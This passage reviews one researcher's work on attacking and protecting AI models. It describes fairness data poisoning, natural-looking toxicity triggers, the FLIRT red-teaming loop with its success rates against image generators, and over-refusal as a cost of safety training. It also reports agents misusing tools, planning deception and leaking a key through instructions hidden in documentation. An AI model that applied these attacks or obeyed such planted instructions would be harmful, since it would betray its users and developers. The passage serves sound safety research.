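The same paper includes a test on artificial data, in which the team chose which features were related. With real data, nobody knows for certain which features are stand-ins for a protected attribute. The team made a second feature closely track the protected attribute, and the model relied on that second feature. Removing the protected attribute then made little difference to fairness, while removing the second feature made the model much fairer but much less accurate.

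### Poisoning a model's fairness

An audit finds disparities in tools that people use, but it seldom shows what caused them or whether they harmed anyone. The name study, for instance, didn't test whether errors on the name Charlotte caused a product to lose a customer's record. In an experiment, the researchers cause the disparity themselves, so they know where it came from, but they also have to invent the circumstances, including what an attacker can do.

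Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. Most earlier work studied attacks on accuracy. In *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (2020), Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues asked whether an attacker could target fairness instead. They suggested that an attacker might want to discredit a government agency by making its model look unfair, or to profit from biased decisions about loans.

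Their first method, the anchoring attack, places false examples close to real ones. For example, a lender's records might include a rejected man and an approved woman. The attacker adds false records of men who resemble him but were approved, and of women who resemble her but were rejected. A model trained on the mixture shifts the line between approval and rejection, and approves more men and fewer women. The attacker can choose the real people at random or pick those who resemble the most others in the data.

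The second method, the influence attack, repeatedly adjusts the false examples to increase the harm they do. It measures the harm to accuracy and adds a term for unfairness, multiplied by a number λ that sets how much unfairness matters to the attacker:

unfairness = (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) d(xᵢ)

N is the number of people, zᵢ is 1 if person i belongs to the advantaged group and 0 otherwise, and z̄ is the average of z. The distance d(xᵢ) is positive when the model accepts person i and negative when it rejects them, and it is farther from zero when the case is less borderline. The sum is high when the model firmly accepts one group and firmly rejects the other.

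The team ran both attacks on three datasets, with gender as the protected attribute. The models predicted whether people were good credit risks, whether defendants would reoffend within two years (using the COMPAS records), and whether people had ever taken cocaine. The team measured the gap between the sexes in selection rates and in true positive rates, which correspond to demographic parity and equal opportunity. An existing attack on accuracy greatly reduced accuracy but had little effect on fairness. The influence attack harmed fairness the most, more than a fairness attack that other researchers had published in 2020. The anchoring attack also outperformed that attack in most cases, and it usually did less harm to accuracy, which makes it harder to notice.

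These experiments show that false training examples alone can make a model unfair, but the team assumed a very powerful attacker. In the most extreme setting, there were as many false examples as real ones. The influence attack also tuned its examples against the test data, which a real attacker would rarely have. The false examples did have to get past a filter for unusual data, which makes the test more realistic. The team left open whether existing defences against poisoning would stop these attacks.

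### Provoking toxic replies, and a defence

Mehrabi's last attack study at USC was the closest to the red-teaming she later did at Amazon. Researchers already knew how to make a chatbot produce toxic language with strings of gibberish, but gibberish is easy to detect. In *Robust Conversational Agents against Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers*, Mehrabi, Beirami and colleagues (2022) tested whether natural-looking messages could do the same. They set up 100 conversations between two copies of DialoGPT, a small chatbot. Half started from neutral topics and half from more sensitive ones. In the third turn, one copy sent the other a message meant to trigger toxic language.

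Human raters judged the reply toxic for about 20% of the natural-sounding adversarial messages, a share known as the attack success rate. Gibberish succeeded about as often, and the rate differed little between neutral and sensitive topics. The team pointed out that ordinary users could trigger the same replies by accident, and that natural-sounding messages would still reach a voice assistant that never receives gibberish.

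Their defence starts with a classifier that checks the chatbot's reply before anyone sees it. If the reply is toxic, one tool finds the word in it that did most to trigger the classifier. A second tool finds the word in the user's message that did most to produce that word. The chatbot then writes a new reply with the user's word hidden, and the process repeats if the new reply is also toxic. Hiding one word was nearly always enough to produce a non-toxic reply.

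The defence removed 100% of toxic replies according to that classifier, a result that was almost guaranteed because the defence keeps trying until the classifier rates the reply as non-toxic. Members of the team also wrote their own provocations, which worked 10% of the time, and one round of the defence cut the toxic replies by 70%. They then tested the defence on GPT-2, an early language model, with 100,000 prompts. Toxic output fell by 81% according to the defence's own classifier, but only by 31% and 23% according to two others. The defence clearly reduced toxic output, though probably by much less than 100%.

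A simpler defence, which changes the subject whenever a reply is toxic, also scored 100%. Human raters found its replies much less relevant, although they rated only 27 conversations for each defence. The team's method works word by word, and they acknowledged that it might fail on a sentence that is hostile as a whole but contains no hostile word.

### What persists

The error rates in these studies are out of date. DialoGPT, GPT-2 and the 2019 name-finding systems are far weaker than current language models, which learn most of their everyday facts from general text rather than from ConceptNet.

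The way bias enters models has changed less. Training data is still a source of it, according to *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*. *Common Sense Bias Modeling for Classification Tasks*, a 2025 conference paper on images, starts from the observation that correlations in an ordinary dataset can distort a classifier's decision boundary, as poisoning does, without any attacker. Mehrabi and her co-authors designed their name benchmark to run on any system, even one whose inner workings are secret, so it would be easy to test whether a 2026 model still mistakes the name Charlotte for a city.

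## Automated red-teaming and safety training at Amazon

Mehrabi's work at Amazon was mostly about models that generate images and text. As an intern at Amazon Alexa, she studied how image generators handle ambiguous requests. For *Is the Elephant Flying?*, Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues (2022) collected 1,200 of these, such as "an elephant and a bird flying", which doesn't specify whether the elephant is flying too. In 355 of them, the missing information was about a person, such as the sex or skin colour of a florist. A language model wrote a clarifying question, a person answered it, and the team added the answer to the prompt before giving it to one of two DALL-E models. With the answer added, the pictures matched the person's intention more often overall, but they could match it less often for sentences like "The girl approaches the shelf with a green plate", where the plate could be with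 the girl or on the shelf. Asking the user also avoids having to decide what share of women among pictures of doctors is fair, at least when the user cares who the doctor is. The work appeared at the ACL conference in 2023, and *CCG Diffusion* (2026), which applies formal grammar to image generation, cites it.

### Searching for unsafe images

Mehrabi then turned to attacking image generators. Red-teaming by hand is expensive and hard to scale, so Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *FLIRT*, automated it. FLIRT stands for Feedback Loop In-context Red Teaming. In-context learning means steering a language model by examples placed in its prompt, without changing its weights. The attacker in FLIRT is a language model that starts with a few test prompts written by people, and each round has four steps:

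1. The attacking model reads its current examples and writes a new prompt of the same kind.
2. The target model turns that prompt into an image.
3. Two classifiers check the image, one for nudity and one for offensive content more broadly.
4. If either classifier marks the image as unsafe, the new prompt becomes a candidate to replace one of the examples.

The loop needs only the target's output, so it works on models whose inner workings are secret. It also takes less computation than the word-by-word search in Mehrabi's 2022 toxicity study.

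The team compared four strategies for the last step. "First in, first out" drops the oldest example, so after a few successes all the human-written examples are gone and the search may drift from the harm the testers had in mind. "Last in, first out" (LIFO) replaces only the newest example, which keeps the search on topic.

The scoring strategy tries the new prompt in each position on the list and keeps whichever list X scores highest, including the old one:

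Score(X) = λ₁O₁(X) + λ₂O₂(X) + …

Each O measures one goal, and its λ sets how much that goal matters. O₁ might add up the classifiers' probabilities that the examples lead to unsafe images, while O₂ might measure how much the examples differ from one another. The fourth strategy, scoring-LIFO, replaces the newest example only if that raises the score or the list hasn't changed for a long time.

The targets were Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, and four versions of it with increasingly strong protection against unsafe images. The attacker was GPT-Neo, a small language model. The baseline was a 2022 method by Ethan Perez and colleagues, which generates 1,000 prompts, samples examples from them, favoring the successful ones, and uses those examples to generate 1,000 more. It doesn't keep learning as it runs.

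The table gives attack success rates, with the share of unique prompts in brackets. The scoring strategy aimed only at success in this test.

| Target | First in, first out | LIFO | Scoring | Scoring-LIFO | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 54% (40%) | 63% (94%) | 85% (57%) | 70% (97%) | 34% (98%) |
| Weak protection | 62% (47%) | 61% (97%) | 79% (72%) | 68% (97%) | 34% (97%) |
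| Medium protection | 55% (67%) | 50% (97%) | 91% (31%) | 56% (95%) | 24% (99%) |
| Strong protection | 67% (33%) | 39% (96%) | 85% (38%) | 42% (92%) | 19% (99%) |
| Maximum protection | 47% (47%) | 33% (97%) | 41% (89%) | 35% (97%) | 14% (98%) |

Scoring had the highest success rate on four of the five targets, partly because it repeated itself. Against the target with medium protection, only 31% of its prompts were unique, so it found at most about 310 different working prompts in 1,000 attempts. Scoring-LIFO succeeded much less often but found at least 510, and the baseline found about 230. Repairing a model requires many different examples of failure, so scoring-LIFO was the better choice for that target and for unprotected Stable Diffusion.

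The amount of repetition in the attacker's prompts depended heavily on which language model wrote them. Against weak protection, the scoring method succeeded 87% of the time with BLOOM as the attacker, but only 4% of the prompts were unique. With Falcon, it succeeded 95% of the time and 91% of the prompts were unique. Adding diversity to the score also reduced repetition but somewhat lowered the success rate.

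Prompts could succeed without toxic wording. When the team added a penalty for it, the share of toxic prompts against unprotected Stable Diffusion fell from 83% to 7%, and the success rate fell from 93% to 54%. A filter that checks only the user's words for toxicity would miss most of these attacks. Many prompts also worked on other models. Of those that succeeded against unprotected Stable Diffusion, 55% also worked against the version with maximum protection.

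### What the classifiers leave out

FLIRT uses the same classifiers to guide the search and to count its successes. If one of them misclassified spilled ketchup as blood, the attacker would learn to prompt for ketchup, and every picture of it would count as unsafe. A harm that neither classifier detects would never enter the list of examples, so the search would not be guided towards it.

Mehrabi and her co-authors tested the effect of classifier errors by flipping up to 20% of the labels at random. Scoring still succeeded 78% of the time and beat the other strategies. But this test misses the main problem, because a consistent mistake, such as the one about ketchup, would pull the search in a particular direction and random errors don't. Mehrabi's 2022 defence against toxic replies had already shown how much the choice of classifier can matter, since it did far better when judged by its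 own classifier than by two others.

FLIRT's success rates are therefore more useful for comparing strategies than for estimating how many images a person would find unsafe. The team said people could judge the images instead of the classifiers, but preferred not to expose anyone to so many disturbing images.

Amazon adapted FLIRT for its own products. The version described in its technical report on the Nova models (Amazon, 2025) starts from prompts that human testers had flagged. The company used it in several languages and kinds of media, and in multi-turn conversations. It also used FLIRT to look for false refusals, which the original experiments didn't cover.

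### Writing safety data automatically

Once testers have found failures, developers can try to correct them by training the model on safety alignment data, which are examples of how to handle harmful requests under the developer's policy. Paying people to write these examples is expensive, so developers often have a language model write them. In a common method called Self-Instruct, the model is given a few earlier examples and writes another. Its prompt never includes the whole dataset, so it can return to the same few subjects and miss others entirely.

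*Data Advisor* (Wang, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2024) added a running summary of what the dataset covers. In each round, a language model updates the summary, identifies a harm missing from it, and writes new prompts about that harm. If the summary includes violence and self-harm but not cyberbullying, the next prompt might be about spreading rumours online. A separate, safety-trained model writes the answers.

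The team generated 10,000 prompts with Data Advisor and 10,000 with Self-Instruct, mixed each set with 9,000 ordinary instructions, and trained three 7-billion-parameter models on each mixture. On CatQA, a set of 550 harmful questions, the share of safe answers rose by an average of 51.6 points with Data Advisor and 41.5 with Self-Instruct. On the 700 questions of BeaverTails, it rose by 31.3 and 26.7 points. Data Advisor's models also scored 1.6 points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Data Advisor's prompts were far more varied, which probably explains much of the gain.

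The ordinary instructions were essential. When the team trained one model, Mistral, on safety data alone, over 99% of its answers were safe, but its MMLU score was lower than before any training.

Data Advisor uses a fairly loose definition of a gap. In the team's check, 75% of the harms it proposed were new to the list, but they weren't necessarily important. Round 182 produced algorithmic discrimination in hiring, a real problem close to Mehrabi's earlier work, while round 453 produced the vague category "Conceptual Discombobulation". The team instructed the model to be creative but gave it no information about what users actually request or which harms are worst. A developer with records of real misuse could probably write better instructions.

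### Safety reasoning and its cost

Once the prompts are chosen, the model still has to learn how to answer them. A model that learns only from finished refusals may pick up on alarming words instead of the reasons for refusing. This can lead to over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones, such as the software question "How to kill a Python program?"

Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs*, wrote training examples that include the reasoning. Their method has three stages:

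1. One copy of a language model lists what the user might want, both innocent and malicious, and another drafts some reasoning and an answer under five written safety policies.
2. Two copies take turns correcting the draft until one agrees with the other, or until they have used up three rounds.
3. A final copy removes repetition, deceptive reasoning and anything that conflicts with the policies.

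In one example, a user fed up with a neighbour's loud music asks how to make an explosive. The finished reasoning covers the user's frustration and the policies that forbid helping, and includes a suggestion to talk to the neighbour or call the authorities.

The team trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral, on about 9,000 of these examples, half of which covered ordinary subjects. Only Qwen already had safety training. (The paper calls the other model Mixtral, but the version it names is the smaller Mistral 7B.) For comparison, the team also trained both models on ordinary safe answers without reasoning. All figures in the table are percentages, and higher is better.

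| Test | Mistral, before | Mistral, ordinary answers | Mistral, with reasoning | Qwen, before | Qwen, ordinary answers | Qwen, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, BeaverTails | 76.00 | 79.57 | 96.00 | 94.14 | 87.95 | 97.00 |
| Safe answers, WildChat (real users' prompts) | 31.00 | 33.50 | 85.95 | 95.50 | 59.42 | 96.50 |
| Safe answers, StrongREJECT (disguised requests) | 51.09 | 67.01 | 94.04 | 72.84 | 59.48 | 95.39 |
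| Harmless requests not refused, XSTest | 98.80 | 87.60 | 91.84 | 99.20 | 98.00 | 93.60 |
| Correct answers, five MMLU subjects | 35.42 | 31.38 | 34.51 | 75.78 | 55.73 | 60.52 |

Qwen's share of safe answers on StrongREJECT rose from 72.84% to 95.39%, or about 850 fewer unsafe answers across the test's 3,756 disguised requests. But its MMLU accuracy fell sharply, from 75.78% to 60.52%, and over-refusal rose from 0.8% to 6.4%.

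The reasoning probably didn't cause most of the lost accuracy, because training on ordinary answers lowered Qwen's accuracy even more. The team suspected that the extra training made the models forget things and refuse more. The grading may also have contributed, since it accepted only one unambiguous letter and counted a hedged answer as wrong. Whatever the cause, a developer would have to fix the problem before using this method on a model that people also rely on for accurate answers.

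Amazon Science's article on the work, *Multiagent AI for generating chain-of-thought training data*, mentions "some trade-offs" but leads with an average improvement of 29%. That figure matches the average of the ten relative changes from "before" to "with reasoning" in the table, and most of it comes from Mistral's increase on WildChat from 31% to 86%. For Qwen alone, the average is about 2%.

Kumarage and colleagues also tried a further stage of training, in which a model learns to prefer good reasoning over bad. They needed convincing bad examples, so they adapted FLIRT's feedback loop to find misleading statements that would push the model into flawed reasoning. After this stage, Mistral's safe answers on WildChat rose from 86% to 94%, but its refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 8% to 19%. When bad examples were chosen the usual way, the model was 100% safe but refused 48% of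 harmless requests.

More recent work at Meta suggests that a developer can reduce both successful attacks and refusals of harmless requests. According to Meta's July 2026 report, attack success on StrongREJECT v2 fell from 25.2% for Muse Spark 1.0 to 0.5% for version 1.1, or from about 51 of the 202 forbidden requests to one. Refusals of harmless requests on a separate test fell from 8.0% to 4.8%. Meta's testers first made each forbidden request plainly, then disguised it in simple and more complex ways, and finally had a language model press for an answer over several turns, stopping as soon as an attempt worked. Meta had trained the model against such attacks.

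These results aren't comparable with Qwen's because StrongREJECT v2 is Meta's internal test and uses different requests and attacks. They also depend on an automated judge, as FLIRT's did. Meta revised its judge to reduce false alarms after its first Muse Spark report, and the measured attack success against version 1.0 of the model fell, though the model hadn't changed. Meta credits the July report to whole teams, and the improvement isn't evidence of anything Mehrabi did.

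### Testing agents together

An AI agent can do harm without writing an unsafe reply, for example by misusing a tool or misleading another agent. *Kaleidoscopic Teaming in Multi Agent Simulations* (2025), another of Mehrabi's papers, extends FLIRT's approach to these cases. The attacking model writes a scenario instead of a prompt. The test covers the agents' reasoning, actions and messages to each other as well as their final answers.

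The simulation has 100 agents with different specialities, such as finance or health, and 32 tools between them. In each round, the program picks one or more agents and the attacking model writes a task for them. A second model sets whose turn it is and each agent's beliefs or feelings. Several judges then score every agent from −2 (catastrophic harm) to 2 (very helpful), and the lowest score counts. Another model summarises each agent's weaknesses for the attacking model to use next time.

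The team tested four models as agents, with two attackers and three ways of using past results, for 100 rounds each. The table shows the share of scenarios in which at least one agent behaved unsafely, as a range across those three ways.

| Model behind the agents | Nova Lite as attacker | DeepSeek R1 as attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10–16% | 7–11% |
| Nova Pro | 24–33% | 50–70% |
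| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70–82% | 27–66% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 67–74% | 87–96% |

Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept the same safety rank, first place, whichever model wrote the attack scenarios, although the paper reports that the whole ranking stayed the same. Nova Pro was clearly safer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet when Nova Lite wrote the scenarios and slightly less safe when DeepSeek R1 wrote them. A developer who tests with one attacker could therefore get the wrong ranking.

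Scenarios with several agents always exposed more failures than scenarios with one. Adding agents raises the failure rate even if they don't influence each other, because a scenario counts as a failure if any agent in it fails. If each agent independently had a 20% chance of behaving unsafely, a scenario with one agent would fail 20% of the time, and a scenario with three would fail 49% of the time. The agents might also bring out bad behaviour in each other, as when one agent in the paper's illustration gives away dangerous instructions and another starts planning to deceive. Comparing failures per agent would have been a better test of this.

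The judging is better supported than FLIRT's. One of the paper's authors checked 50 scenarios involving 156 agents and agreed with 90.7% of the judges' decisions. That author also read the judges' explanations, so an outside checker would have been more convincing.

Agents remain much harder to protect than chatbots. In Meta's July 2026 tests, attackers tried to make a coding agent leak a secret key by hiding instructions in the documentation it reads. Muse Spark 1.1, which complied with almost none of the forbidden requests in StrongREJECT v2, leaked the key 24% of the time on the first attempt and 68% of the time within five attempts. Meta ran this test without outside safeguards, and it advises developers to restrict which tools an agent can use and where it can send data.
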